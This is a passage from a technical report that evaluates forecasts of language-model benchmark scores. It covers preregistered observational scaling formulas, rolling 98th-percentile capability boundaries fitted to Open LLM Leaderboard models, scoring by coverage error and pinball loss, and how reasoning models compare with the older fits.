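which is 1.4 points for 100 models. With so few exceedances, the exact probabilities are more informative. A correct boundary would have five or more exceedances in about 5% of such tests, and eight or more in only about 0.1%. In the other direction, a boundary that 4% of all models exceed would show two or fewer exceedances in 23% of tests. A sample of 100 can thus expose a badly outdated boundary but will often miss a doubling of the exceedance rate.

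These figures assume that models exceed the boundary independently, but derivatives of one base model tend to exceed it together. If the correlation between any two models' exceedances is 0.1, the effective sample size of 100 models is about nine, and the sampling error rises from 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points. Eight exceedances would then be weak evidence that the boundary had moved.

A forecast with good average coverage can still be wrong at particular levels of compute. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, point out that predictions can have perfect average coverage while ignoring the input altogether. For example, a flat line with 98% of all models below it may be far too high for small models and too low for large ones, so that every model above the line is a large one.

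Zhang and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models into bins by training compute and calculating the coverage error in each, but small bins are noisy. In a bin of 20 models, the error is +2 points with no exceedances and −3 with one, so even a correct boundary cannot score zero. Chance alone would give it an average absolute error of about 2.7 points over many such bins. A tester should publish the number of models and exceedances in each bin alongside the percentages.

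Coverage also doesn't measure the size of the misses. Eight models that exceed the boundary by 1 point count the same as eight that exceed it by 30. *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss* (2024) reports an example from another field, in which intervals designed to contain 90% of results contained only 61.2%. The intervals were consistently slightly too narrow, so many results fell just outside them.

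### Pinball loss

Pinball loss takes the size of each miss into account and penalizes the two directions differently. For a boundary with the intended share τ of models below it, and a model whose score is r above the boundary (negative if below), the loss is

pinball loss = max(τ r, (τ − 1) r)

With τ = 0.98, a model 0.10 above the boundary has a loss of 0.098, which is 49 times the loss of 0.002 for a model 0.10 below it. The average loss over a large population is lowest when 98% of the models lie below the boundary, so Zhang and colleagues use a version of this loss to fit the curve as well as to score it. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, as *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes, and the average loss is lowest when the forecast is the median.

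The average loss does not show which side of the boundary the misses are on. Suppose 8 of 100 models exceed the boundary by 1 point and the other 92 are each 20 points below it. The 8 stronger models contribute 0.08 to the total loss and the 92 weaker ones 0.37. If the weaker models were 30 points below instead, the total would rise by 0.18, even though the best models had not changed. A higher loss in a later period could therefore mean that the best models exceeded the boundary by more or that developers released more weak models. The coverage error helps to distinguish the two.

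Zhang and colleagues smooth the corner in the loss formula to make the curve easier for a computer to fit. Their version is almost identical to the original at 10 points above or below the boundary, but a model exactly on the boundary has a loss of 0.014 instead of zero. Average losses from the two versions are therefore not comparable. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) notes that the loss also depends on the spread of the scores and on τ, so averages from different benchmarks or different values of τ are not comparable either.

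A lower pinball loss doesn't guarantee better coverage. Chung and colleagues prove that for any set of quantile predictions with perfect average coverage on a finite dataset, another set has a lower loss but worse coverage. In Zhang and colleagues' results on later models, a more flexible curve had a slightly lower pinball loss than the S-curve (0.00492 against 0.00493) but a larger average coverage error (2.4 points against 2.2).

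## The forecasts registered in May 2024 and their results

A preregistered forecast requires publishing the formula, coefficients and scoring rule before the models appear, whereas a release-date holdout reconstructs a forecast that someone could have made. Ruan and colleagues preregistered their formulas on 17 May 2024, in the first version of their paper, and promised to check them on new models after four months. They added the results in September.

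### What a registration has to fix

Registration limits the choices forecasters can make after seeing the results. They have to publish the coefficients as well as the type of curve, because otherwise they could refit the curve to whatever happens. Two decimal places per coefficient are enough for this kind of formula. Every input lies between 0 and 1, so rounding eight weights and an intercept shifts a prediction by at most 0.045 logits, or about one percentage point.

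A model can get different scores on the same benchmark with different prompts or software, so the inputs need as much care as the formula. In the May formula for GSM8K with chain of thought, MMLU has a weight of 5.08, so measuring MMLU 3 points higher would raise a prediction of 50% to about 54%. A forecaster free to choose between two published MMLU scores could therefore hide a small error. The registration should specify the software version, the prompts, and what to do if an input score is missing.

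The registration must also define which future models count and set a closing date for including them. Developers release far more models than anyone will test, and forecasters who choose among them later may favour families that resemble the ones they know. Without a closing date, they could also stop adding models when the results look good. The registration should also name the error measure, the baseline and the size of error that would count as failure.

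A complete registration for GSM8K could be as short as this: "We will test every base model of at least one billion parameters whose developer first releases the weights between 18 May and 1 September 2024. We will run all benchmarks with the named software and apply the coefficients below without refitting. We will report the mean signed error and the root mean squared error, averaged within model families first. The forecast fails if its root mean squared error exceeds either 10 points or the root mean squared error of the compute curve below."

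The May version of the paper met some of these requirements.

| Requirement | What the May version fixed |
|---|---|
| Formula and coefficients | Eleven formulas, with coefficients to two decimals |
| Inputs | Named benchmarks and evaluation software |
| Eligible models | Models "developed after May 2024", with no rule for choosing among them |
| Timing | An update after four months |
| Error measure | Mean squared error for the paper's tests in general, none specifically for the new models |
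| Baseline | Compute curves printed in the figures but not included in the registration |
| Criterion for failure | None |

The registration constrained the formulas most tightly, and later changes to those would have done the most damage. It put the least constraint on the choice of models and the standard for success, so the results depend partly on the authors' judgment of what makes a forecast "reasonable".

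### The registered formulas

Four of the eleven formulas cover BIG-bench tasks that earlier research had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Three cover GSM8K with different prompting methods, two cover BIG-Bench Hard, and two cover the agent benchmarks AgentBench and AgentBoard.

Ruan and colleagues wrote each formula in three equivalent ways. One uses the principal capability scores, which an outsider can compute only with the component weights and the benchmark averages of the fitted models. Another uses "Llama-2-equivalent" compute, the amount of compute a Llama-2 model would need to match the new model's ability. Entering the new model's actual training compute there would give a wrong prediction. The third uses benchmark scores directly and is the easiest to check. For GSM8K with plain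 prompting, the May formula for the number that goes into the logistic function was

1.52 MMLU + 1.33 ARC-C + 1.28 HellaSwag + 0.76 Winogrande + 0.13 TruthfulQA + 0.24 XWinograd + 2.08 HumanEval − 6.16

The registered formula predicts a new model's score from that model's own results on seven other benchmarks, so it doesn't set a score for any particular model in advance. It could still have been right if Qwen2, Alibaba's next model family, had turned out much stronger or weaker than everyone expected. Forecasts for a future date, such as those Pimpale and colleagues made for 2026, can also be wrong because they misjudge the speed of progress.

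The formulas also used less of the available data than they could have. For GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, Ruan and colleagues registered the same curves they had fitted to only the weaker models for the strength holdout in the same paper, without refitting them to all 77 models. The forecasts therefore did not draw on the results of the largest Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. They had to extrapolate to stronger models as well as later ones, and a failure could have come from either. On the other hand, the Llama-3 results had no influence on the formulas later applied to Llama-3.1, a close relative.

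### Did the coefficients change?

In July 2024, Ruan and colleagues noted in their changelog that fixing "a minor issue" had led to minor numerical deviations. Most of the coefficients differ between the May formulas and those in the version that contains the results. Only the formulas for subtraction, multiplication and AgentBoard have the same benchmark weights in both versions. The word-unscrambling formula differs by 0.01 in one weight, and the other seven differ by more.

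Some coefficients changed with almost no effect on the predictions. The slope on Llama-2-equivalent compute for subtraction went from 2.39 to 5.50 only because the authors switched from natural to base-10 logarithms. The weight on AgentBench's third capability score went from +2.94 to −2.82, but that score is a principal component, and its sign is arbitrary.

The Persian formula is another matter. Its HumanEval weight fell from 2.88 to 1.55 and its XWinograd weight from 1.22 to 0.66, while the weights on GSM8K and MMLU rose. To see how much this matters, take a hypothetical strong base model that scores 60% on ARC-C, TruthfulQA and HumanEval and 80% on the other five input benchmarks. The two sets of formulas give these predictions:

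| Task | May formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 30% | 30% |
| Persian questions | 49% | 41% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 100% | 100% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 98% | 98% |
| GSM8K, plain prompting | 27% | 26% |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 86% | 86% |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 89% | 89% |

The fix hardly changes the predictions for six of the seven tasks. For the Persian questions, it lowers the prediction by 8 points, and by more for models that are good at programming. If the hypothetical model also scored 80% on HumanEval, the May formula would predict 63% and the revised formula 49%. The fix makes less difference for weaker models than for the strong models that the registration was meant to test. For a model that scored 50% on every input, the two formulas predict 7% and 5%.

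In the later version, Ruan and colleagues describe their table as the formulas registered at the paper's first release, but only three exactly match those formulas. Nothing suggests that they changed the others to fit new results, and correcting an error is better than leaving it in. But they made the correction six weeks into the test period, when some of the test models were already public. It would have been better to score both versions and report the original as the registered forecast. Anyone who repeats the test should use the coefficients from the May version.

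### The models in the test

Ruan and colleagues tested the forecasts on 20 base models from eight families, including Llama-3.1, Qwen2, DeepSeek-V2, Gemma-2, Jamba and Yi-1.5. They describe these models as released after May 2024 and by 1 September. They give no rule for choosing these 20 from all the base models released that summer.

At least two of the families, Jamba and DeepSeek-V2, do not meet the date condition, because the papers that introduced them came out in March and early May 2024, before the registration. The original collection of 77 models included neither family, so the predictions still did not use their scores. However, when the authors published the formulas, they could have known how well these models did, so a strict audit would report the two families separately.

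Forecast errors tend to be correlated among models from the same family, so the effective sample size is probably between eight, the number of families, and 20. That is large enough to show that a formula fails for most new families, but too small to measure a modest average error precisely.

The compute baseline is also ambiguous for Jamba and DeepSeek-V2, which are mixture-of-experts models and use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses about 21 billion per token. The usual compute estimate, 6 times parameters times tokens, is eleven times higher with the total count than with the active count. On the compute curve for GSM8K with chain of thought, that difference changes the prediction by 1.4 logits, enough to move it from 50% to 80%. A registration that includes a compute baseline should state which count to use, because otherwise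 the forecaster can make the baseline look worse by choosing the wrong one.

### Results on GSM8K

Ruan and colleagues tested three prompting methods on GSM8K. In plain prompting, the model is given example questions with answers and answers directly. In chain-of-thought prompting, it is given eight examples with worked solutions and writes out its own steps. In self-consistency, it writes five such solutions with some randomness, and the method combines their final answers. These methods are used with ordinary base models and don't turn them into reasoning models.

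They judged the forecasts for the new models "reasonable" overall and more accurate than predictions from compute. The forecasts were weakest for plain prompting, where they called the predictions "a bit off" but said the predictions still followed the general trend and were more accurate than the compute curve. They did not report the size or direction of this error, so it is not evidence that the formulas were systematically too low or too high.

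The errors from the original strength holdout roughly indicate the accuracy one could have hoped for. The May figures give mean squared errors, which this report converts to root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Prompting | Benchmark scores | Training compute | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.6 | 6.2 | 11 |
| Chain of thought | 7.5 | 19 | 44 |
| Self-consistency | 8.2 | 19 | 47 |

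These errors were measured on stronger models that existed in May 2024, not on the 20 later ones. Plain prompting had the smallest error of the three, in large part because its scores were low, but its forecast did worst on the later models. The formula gives 6% for the smallest Llama-2 model and 15% for Phi-2, both among the strongest models in the fit, and 24% for Qwen1.5-72B, one of the strongest in the holdout. With scores this low, a curve can have the wrong slope and still miss by only a few points.

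The same mistake in the slope causes a larger forecasting error for stronger models. The chain-of-thought formula had a better basis, since its predictions for the fitted models already reached 69% for Phi-2. This may explain why scores with plain prompting were harder to forecast, but Ruan and colleagues do not offer an explanation, and the new models may also have learned to do more of the arithmetic without writing it down. Plotting the signed errors against the predicted scores could separate the two explanations. A wrong slope would produce errors that grow steadily with the prediction in both old and new models, while a change in training would shift the new models away from old ones with the same prediction.

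The formulas predicted better than compute did, which is useful but not surprising, since they use the new model's own scores. The May registration didn't include two more demanding baselines, the GSM8K score of the most similar older model and a curve based on MMLU alone. If the MMLU curve did as well as the formulas, the three capability scores would add nothing to this forecast.

### The "emergent" tasks

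The arithmetic forecasts were so high that later models could exceed them only by a little. The subtraction formula predicts almost 100% for any strong base model, including 99.9% for Google's Gemma-7B, which was already available in May. The multiplication formula predicts 86% for Gemma-7B and 96% for Qwen1.5-72B. If later models also score near 100%, the errors will be tiny, but many other curves that rise early enough would predict those scores equally well.

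A new model with unusual strengths would be a better test of the subtraction formula. The formula's largest weight, 34.27, is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of common sense, and the next largest, 20.39, is on HumanEval. Resolving ambiguous pronouns in several languages has no obvious connection to subtraction, so XWinograd scores probably reflected some other difference among the small models used to fit the formula. One additional point on XWinograd raises the predicted odds of a correct subtraction by about 40%, so the formula's prediction could easily be far too low for a model trained mainly on English text.

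For the hypothetical strong model above, the May formulas predict 30% on word unscrambling and 49% on the Persian task. Both predictions are far from the ends of the scale, so the actual scores could fall well above or below them. Results on these two tasks are therefore more informative than those on arithmetic, although the changed coefficients make the Persian result harder to interpret.

Ruan and colleagues also tested predictions for Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model in its family, using a version compressed to 8-bit numbers. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens with around 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, more than 400 times the usual cutoff. To see how far back they could move the cutoff, they tried 2.5 × 10²², 8.4 × 10²² and 8 × 10²¹ FLOP on three representative emergent tasks and found the predictions still reasonable. This is encouraging for extrapolation to very large models,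 but it is not a result of the registered forecasts, because they chose separate cutoffs for the tasks after the model had come out.

The same update added 95% confidence intervals for some of the predictions. The observed scores fell within them, but the intervals were wide where few of the fitted models did better than guessing, as on the Persian questions. If such intervals had been registered in May, readers could have judged whether the plain-prompting miss was larger than expected. An interval computed afterwards can still help if it uses only the original data and allows for errors that related models share.

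### New benchmarks fitted after the registration

The September update also contains a set of tests separate from the registered one. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had meanwhile switched to harder benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues fitted new curves for three of them: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH (competition problems), and BIG-Bench Hard. They found that the curves predicted the performance of larger models reasonably well, and again better than compute did.

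The researchers made the important choices after the new benchmarks and many of the new models were available. They left out IFEval and MUSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, because the existing open models had barely begun to make progress on them, and MMLU-Pro because predicting it from the original benchmarks would have been trivial. These reasons are sensible, but the exclusions removed two predictions that might have failed and one that would probably have succeeded. The result shows that the method can be applied to new benchmarks, but not that a formula from May worked on them.

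The compute cutoffs for these fits also probably contain a misprint. The paper says that the harder benchmarks needed a higher cutoff than the usual 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, but it prints 16.8, 25.2 and 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which are all far lower. The exponent was presumably meant to be 22, which would make the cutoffs exactly two, three and one times the usual one. Anyone reproducing the fits from the printed numbers would leave out many of the models.

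BIG-Bench Hard appears in both the registration and the leaderboard test. The registration has two formulas for it, one for plain prompting and one for chain of thought. The leaderboard test uses a new fit, so a good result there does not confirm the registered formulas.

### What the four months left out

The 20 new models could not be used to test the two agent formulas because they were all base models, and Ruan and colleagues had fitted the formulas to instruction-tuned models such as Llama-2-Chat. In a separate check on existing models, they fitted the AgentBench formula to the weaker 80% and predicted the scores of the stronger 20%. The predictions were somewhat too low. This check did not use later releases, but it gives a reason to watch for underprediction on agent tasks.

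The test included no reasoning models because it ended on 1 September 2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1. A longer test would also have excluded them, because it was limited to base models and reasoning models are produced by post-training. The good results on GSM8K are for a relation among base models that developers still built with broadly similar methods, and the new models were released within months of the old ones.

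The formulas can still be tested on reasoning models in two ways. One could enter the base model's scores and compare the prediction with the reasoning model's result, in which case the error would include everything that reinforcement learning added. One could also measure all the inputs again on the reasoning model, which tests whether the old relation between benchmarks still holds. Both tests soon reach the ceiling on GSM8K, where the May chain-of-thought formula predicts 99.4% for a model with perfect scores on all seven inputs. AgentBoard is more promising because its formula predicts at most about 59%, which a reasoning model could exceed by a wide margin.

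## Rolling tests on open-weight models up to March 2025

The registered test by Ruan and colleagues covered 20 base models over one summer. Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of prediction on thousands of post-trained models, in three rounds that ran to March 2025. They reconstructed past forecasts instead of registering new ones, and all the scores came from the same benchmarks and evaluation pipeline.

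### The leaderboard and the boundary

The data come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed on 13 March 2025. It ranked open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further, on six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MUSR, IFEval and MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH collection). Most entries are fine-tunes made by the community rather than the base models' developers. Most are also based on small models. The data up to June 2024 include many derivatives of Llama-3-8B and 132 of Mistral-7B, but only 26 of the much larger Llama-3-70B.

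Each derivative gets the training compute of its base model. The capability boundary for a benchmark is an S-curve in the logarithm of this compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

Here z is log₁₀ of training compute and σ is the logistic function from the observational scaling law. The boundary approaches y₀ at very low compute and y₀ + L at very high compute, and both limits must lie between 0 and 1. The parameter a shifts the curve sideways, and β sets its steepness. Since β can't be negative, the boundary never falls as compute rises.

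That restriction fits the best post-trained models better than base models. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute quite often scored lower than base models with less. The best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute.

To fit the curve, they choose the four parameters that minimize the smoothed pinball loss at τ = 0.98 plus a small penalty on extreme parameter values. The 98th percentile is much less sensitive than the record score to the number of uploads and to freak results. A record tends to rise as more people try, even if nobody's methods improve, so many uploads in one quarter would look like progress. A single freak result, like that of the Llama-3.2-1B derivative described earlier, can also set a record.

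At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary fitted to all periods together is 83% on IFEval, 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on both MUSR and MATH Level 5, and 42% on GPQA. Training a model with 14 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens would use about 10²⁴ FLOP. Because this fit uses the whole collection, the six figures are not forecasts. The rolling test fits separate curves.

### How to repeat the test

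1. For every model, record its date, its six scores and the training compute of its base model.
2. Sort the models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025.
3. Choose a benchmark and fit the boundary to the models of one period alone.
4. From the next period, remove any model whose training compute lies outside the range of the fitting period.
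5. Divide the remaining models into bins by compute. Calculate the coverage error in each bin and the average pinball loss.
6. Do this for all three pairs of neighbouring periods and all six benchmarks, which gives 18 sets of results.

Because of step 4, larger scale can't explain why later models exceed the boundary. The likely explanations are better post-training, better pretraining data or a change in who submits models.

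The fit in step 3 leaves out all models released before the chosen period. A forecaster in October 2024 would probably have used every model released by then, which gives more data but mixes older methods with newer ones. Because the curve is refitted every quarter, the test only measures predictions one period ahead. If a boundary drifted slowly, each new fit would adjust to the drift, and all three rounds could look acceptable while a curve from June 2024 became steadily less accurate. Anyone who repeats the test should also score the earliest curve on the last period.

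Zhang and colleagues fill the bins in order of compute, starting from the lowest in the fitting period and adding models until each bin is large enough. They merge any bin that ends up too small with a neighbour. Models with equal compute always go in the same bin, and hundreds of models have exactly the same compute. All the derivatives of Llama-3-8B therefore fall into one bin and can dominate it.

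The settings of the loss function had little effect on the predictions. Zhang and colleagues split each period at random into two halves, used these to tune the amount of smoothing and the strength of the penalty, and scored the resulting curves on the next period. The errors were essentially the same as with their fixed settings (κ = 50 for the smoothing and λ = 0.001 for the penalty). Only a much stronger penalty, λ = 0.1, made the predictions clearly worse. Their formula sums the loss over all models, of which there are hundreds. In a program that averages the loss instead, the same λ has a far stronger effect, because averaging shrinks the loss but not the penalty.

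Running the benchmarks takes the most resources for someone without a ready-made leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this work by choosing which models to evaluate, with the evaluation budget measured in model parameters. Their method starts with a few models at the extremes of compute and near the steepest part of the boundary. It then keeps adding the model that most reduces the boundary's expected uncertainty per parameter, favoring bins with few models so far. About 20% of the full budget gave nearly the same boundaries as all the data, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MUSR. The method reduces the evaluations needed to fit a boundary, but testing one still takes many later models, since only about one in fifty should exceed a correct boundary.

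### Errors on the next period

Zhang and colleagues compared the S-curve with three alternatives. The first, a constant, is one score for all models, whatever their compute. The second, a binwise estimate, is a separate constant for each bin. The third, an I-spline, is a flexible curve that can rise at varying rates but never fall. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks and three rounds. Calibration error is the average absolute coverage error in a bin, in percentage points. Pinball losses are multiplied by 1,000.

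| Estimator | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.35 | 6.23 |
| Binwise | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.01 | 5.00 |
| I-spline | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.00 | 4.92 |
| S-curve | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.08 | 4.93 |

Using compute at all accounted for more than half of the S-curve's improvement over the constant in calibration error on later models, since even the crude bins had an error of only 2.8. The S-curve's pinball loss is 0.0013 lower than the constant's. Lowering the boundary by 6.5 points without any more models scoring above it would reduce the loss by the same amount, so a model's compute is worth knowing.

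The choice among the three compute-based estimators matters less. The binwise estimate had the lowest calibration error on the period it was fitted to, but its error rose by more than a point on the next, which suggests that it had partly fitted noise specific to one quarter. The S-curve's error rose by only 0.4 points. Its small lead over the I-spline in calibration error could easily be chance, since there were only three rounds and all six benchmarks used largely the same models. Simplicity is a better reason to prefer the S-curve.

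Chance could account for much of a calibration error of 2.2 points, since even a correct boundary would have an average error of about 1.5 points in bins of 50 independent models and 1.1 in bins of 100. A useless boundary set at a score of 100% would also beat all four estimators, with an error of exactly 2 points. The pinball loss does penalize this boundary. If later models averaged 40%, its loss would be 12 thousandths, more than twice that of the S-curve.

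The two measures can also move in opposite directions. From the fitting period to the next one, the constant's calibration error fell by half a point, but its pinball loss rose by 16%. The S-curve's pinball loss rose by 21%. An average over six benchmarks can't show whether the strongest or the weakest models caused the rise in loss.

### Results by benchmark

On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, coverage on later models stayed within about 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, and the pinball loss was stable from period to period. The stable loss is reassuring because coverage would also have stayed close to 98% if the old boundary had become far too high. For these four benchmarks, a developer could have used one quarter's curve in the next quarter without being misled about the best scores.

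The evidence is stronger for some of the four than for others. On GPQA, the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP is only 17 points above the 25% expected from guessing. If models make little progress on a benchmark, its boundary barely moves, and almost any curve fitted to the earlier scores will pass. MMLU-Pro is a better test because its scores covered a wider range and larger models kept a clear advantage.

The predictions failed most on MATH Level 5. Too many later models exceeded the old boundary, especially in the earliest round, which used curves fitted to models up to June 2024 to predict results for July to September. IFEval showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. Pinball loss also rose, so some models exceeded the boundary by more than a slight margin. The curves underpredicted performance on both benchmarks, and a developer who relied on the June curves would have expected too little from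 a given compute budget.

Open-weight models were already outperforming the maths boundary in the summer of 2024. Reasoning models can't explain this, because OpenAI didn't release o1 until September 2024 and kept its weights and method private. The cause was apparently either earlier improvements in training data and post-training, or increased training on problems similar to those in the test.

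The large deviations came from a few compute bins in the middle and upper part of the range. The old boundary would probably still have been usable for planning a small model, but it would have set too low a target for a larger one.

Zhang and colleagues describe the maths boundary as advancing consistently over time. But in their plots against model size instead of compute, MATH Level 5 and IFEval scores at a fixed number of parameters improved at first and then tended to stabilize in the later periods. The evidence is therefore stronger for an early jump than for a steady rate of progress, and three rounds are too few to extrapolate a rate. The curves against model size otherwise led to largely the same findings, which is useful for testers who know a model's parameter count but not how many tokens its developer trained it on.

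MATH Level 5 and IFEval are also the two benchmarks on which post-training raised scores the most. This fits the idea that a curve based on pretraining compute should stay accurate longest where pretraining largely determines the score. Where post-training matters more, the curve depends on methods that can change within months. Six benchmarks are not many, but a tester can check how much post-training raises scores on a new benchmark before trusting a compute curve there.

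Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most boundaries are stable also depends on their choice of benchmarks. They also fitted boundaries over four periods of the leaderboard's older version, which used easier tests. The boundaries for GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose sharply from one period to the next, so the earliest curves would have been far too low for later models. By the third period, all the benchmarks were saturated, and more compute still clearly raised the boundary only on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

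In a principal component analysis of the newer leaderboard, three components accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the leading one had a boundary that clearly rose with compute. The boundaries for the other two were almost flat. A compute curve may therefore predict a general rise in ability fairly well without predicting what a particular model will be unusually good at.

### The top 2% and typical models

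In a summary for general readers, Zhang and colleagues call the boundary "the best performance reliably achievable" with a given compute budget. That description is too optimistic for most developers of these models. A new fine-tune drawn at random from this population would have only a 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, and its developers would need about 35 independent attempts for an even chance of exceeding it once. A well-equipped laboratory will do better than a random draw, but the rolling test doesn't measure by how much.

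Changes in which models people upload can also hide progress. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models exceed the boundary in the fitting period. In the next period, 40 of 2,000 exceed it, because the best teams have improved but hobbyists have also uploaded another 1,000 weak models. Coverage is still 98%. Coverage can also fall without any progress if people upload fewer weak models, because the same strong models then make up a larger share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary applies only to the models people reported and that selection could shift it. To check for this, a tester could compare the same number of derivatives per base model in each period, or count only models from a fixed list of developers.

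A stable boundary is not evidence that typical models are predictable. While the boundary stayed the same, the median score at a given level of compute could rise by 10 points, for instance because ordinary fine-tuners had caught up with the best, or fall because many new uploads were careless. The pinball loss at τ = 0.98 would barely change in either case, since a model below the boundary that moves 10 points closer to it reduces its own loss by only 0.002. With τ set to 0.5, the same procedure would fit and test the median.

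The results also don't necessarily hold for the strongest commercial models. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the smaller set of frontier models with public compute figures. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, clearly rose with compute, and the S-curve and the I-spline again looked much alike. Scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME did not visibly improve with more compute.

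## How fits on older models fared on reasoning models

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, two months before the Open LLM Leaderboard closed, so reasoning models had little influence on the rolling tests. Zhang and colleagues have since run about 2,400 more open-weight models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, on the same six benchmarks. On five of them, the best new scores were still below the old capability boundaries. On MATH Level 5, some new models exceeded the boundary, mainly those trained with a lot of compute.

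This result overstates how well the compute fits hold up, because the evaluation probably gave many reasoning models no room to reason. Developers' figures show that reasoning can raise a competition maths score by 40 points or more with no change in training compute. The accuracy of fits that predicted from other benchmarks depended on which benchmark they used. In a small test described below, predictions of AIME scores from a knowledge benchmark were 36 points too low on average, while predictions from another maths benchmark were off by about 10 points.

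### The old boundaries on newer models

Zhang and colleagues built the new collection from the most-liked models on the website Hugging Face that would run in the evaluation software. They also hand-picked official releases from late 2025, such as OLMo-3 from the Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Only the models released after the leaderboard closed can test a forecast made from the whole leaderboard. The earlier ones show whether the leaderboard had missed strong models available while it was open.

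The researchers divided the later models by whether their base model had already appeared on the leaderboard. New fine-tunes of old base models stayed below the old boundaries, with no notable exceptions. The outliers they mention are all on MATH Level 5 and apparently belong to new base families. So another year of fine-tuning did little to raise the best scores of the old base models.

New base models are the harder test, but the collection has few of them. A table of base families covers 1,346 of the new models, and at least 78% of those come from families first released in 2024 or earlier. The table names three new families, all small: Qwen3-4B (90 models), Gemma-3-1B (42) and SmolLM3-3B (39).

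Zhang and colleagues give no coverage errors for the new collection. About 48 of the 2,400 models should exceed an exactly correct boundary, so a boundary above all of them would be too high. The new models were also chosen by popularity or by hand, which produces a different mix from leaderboard uploads. The results for the other five benchmarks are therefore evidence against a large underprediction, but they don't show that the boundaries were still accurate.

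The researchers also estimated how the best scores changed at a fixed model size. They pooled the leaderboard with the new results and fitted a 98% boundary q that depends on size and release date:

logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg(t) + θx·g(t)

Here x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, φ(t) is a smooth time trend, and g(t) switches from 0 to 1 in the late period, which lets the effect of size change. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the fitted ceiling on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the earliest date to 94% at the latest, an increase of 6.2 logits. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, an increase of 1.8 logits.

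These ceilings hold model size constant while training compute grows, so they don't measure the errors of a compute curve. Meta pretrained Llama-2-13B on 2 trillion tokens, and Alibaba pretrained Qwen3-14B on about 36 trillion, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). Qwen3-14B therefore used about 19 times as much training compute, and a compute curve would have predicted part of the rise.

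### Whether the reasoning models could reason

Zhang and colleagues don't label the reasoning models in their collection. The collection includes Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which can write a long chain of thought before answering, and Nemotron-Cascade, which NVIDIA trained specifically for reasoning. Fine-tunes of old base models can also be reasoning models, since DeepSeek trained several Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs. Comparing old and new base models therefore doesn't separate ordinary models from reasoning models.

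The paper doesn't state a limit on answer length or whether the models had thinking switched on. It follows the leaderboard's procedure, which dates from before o1. The leaderboard's software normally scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, so the model writes no reasoning. When a model does write its answer, a low length limit can cut off the chain of thought before the model reaches a result, and the answer counts as wrong.

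Other evaluations show that reasoning models can need long outputs. *Qwen3 Technical Report* allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer on most benchmarks and 38,912 on AIME. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) switched thinking off for one task because the chain of thought could reach the output limit before the model answered. Prompts also affect results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that including worked examples, which was standard in older evaluations, consistently lowered R1's performance.

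The GPQA results suggest that many of the new models ran without long reasoning. Qwen3-4B was trained with about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the old GPQA boundary was 42%. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives its score on GPQA Diamond as 42% with thinking off and 56% with thinking on. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard did not use only the Diamond subset. But the collection contains 90 models from the Qwen3-4B family, and if many of them had reasoned at length, some should have clearly exceeded the boundary. Zhang and colleagues report no such scores on GPQA.

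### Two scores at the same training compute

DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, and R1, a reasoning model, allow a more direct test because DeepSeek built both on DeepSeek-V3-Base. This mixture-of-experts model uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any curve that uses only this compute figure predicts the same score for V3 and R1.

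Qwen3 allows an even closer comparison because users can switch its thinking on and off without changing the network. The largest version, Qwen3-235B, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token and took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The table gives percentage scores from *Qwen3 Technical Report*. MATH-500 is a sample of MATH problems at all difficulty levels, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

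| Benchmark | V3 → R1 | Gap in logits | Qwen3-235B, thinking off → on | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 → 79.8 | +1.81 | 40.1 → 85.7 | +2.19 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 → 97.3 | +1.36 | 91.2 → 98.0 | +1.55 |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.1 → 64.3 | +1.29 | 35.3 → 70.7 | +1.49 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 → 71.5 | +0.55 | 62.9 → 71.1 | +0.37 |
| MMLU-Redux | 89.1 → 92.9 | +0.47 | 89.2 → 92.7 | +0.43 |
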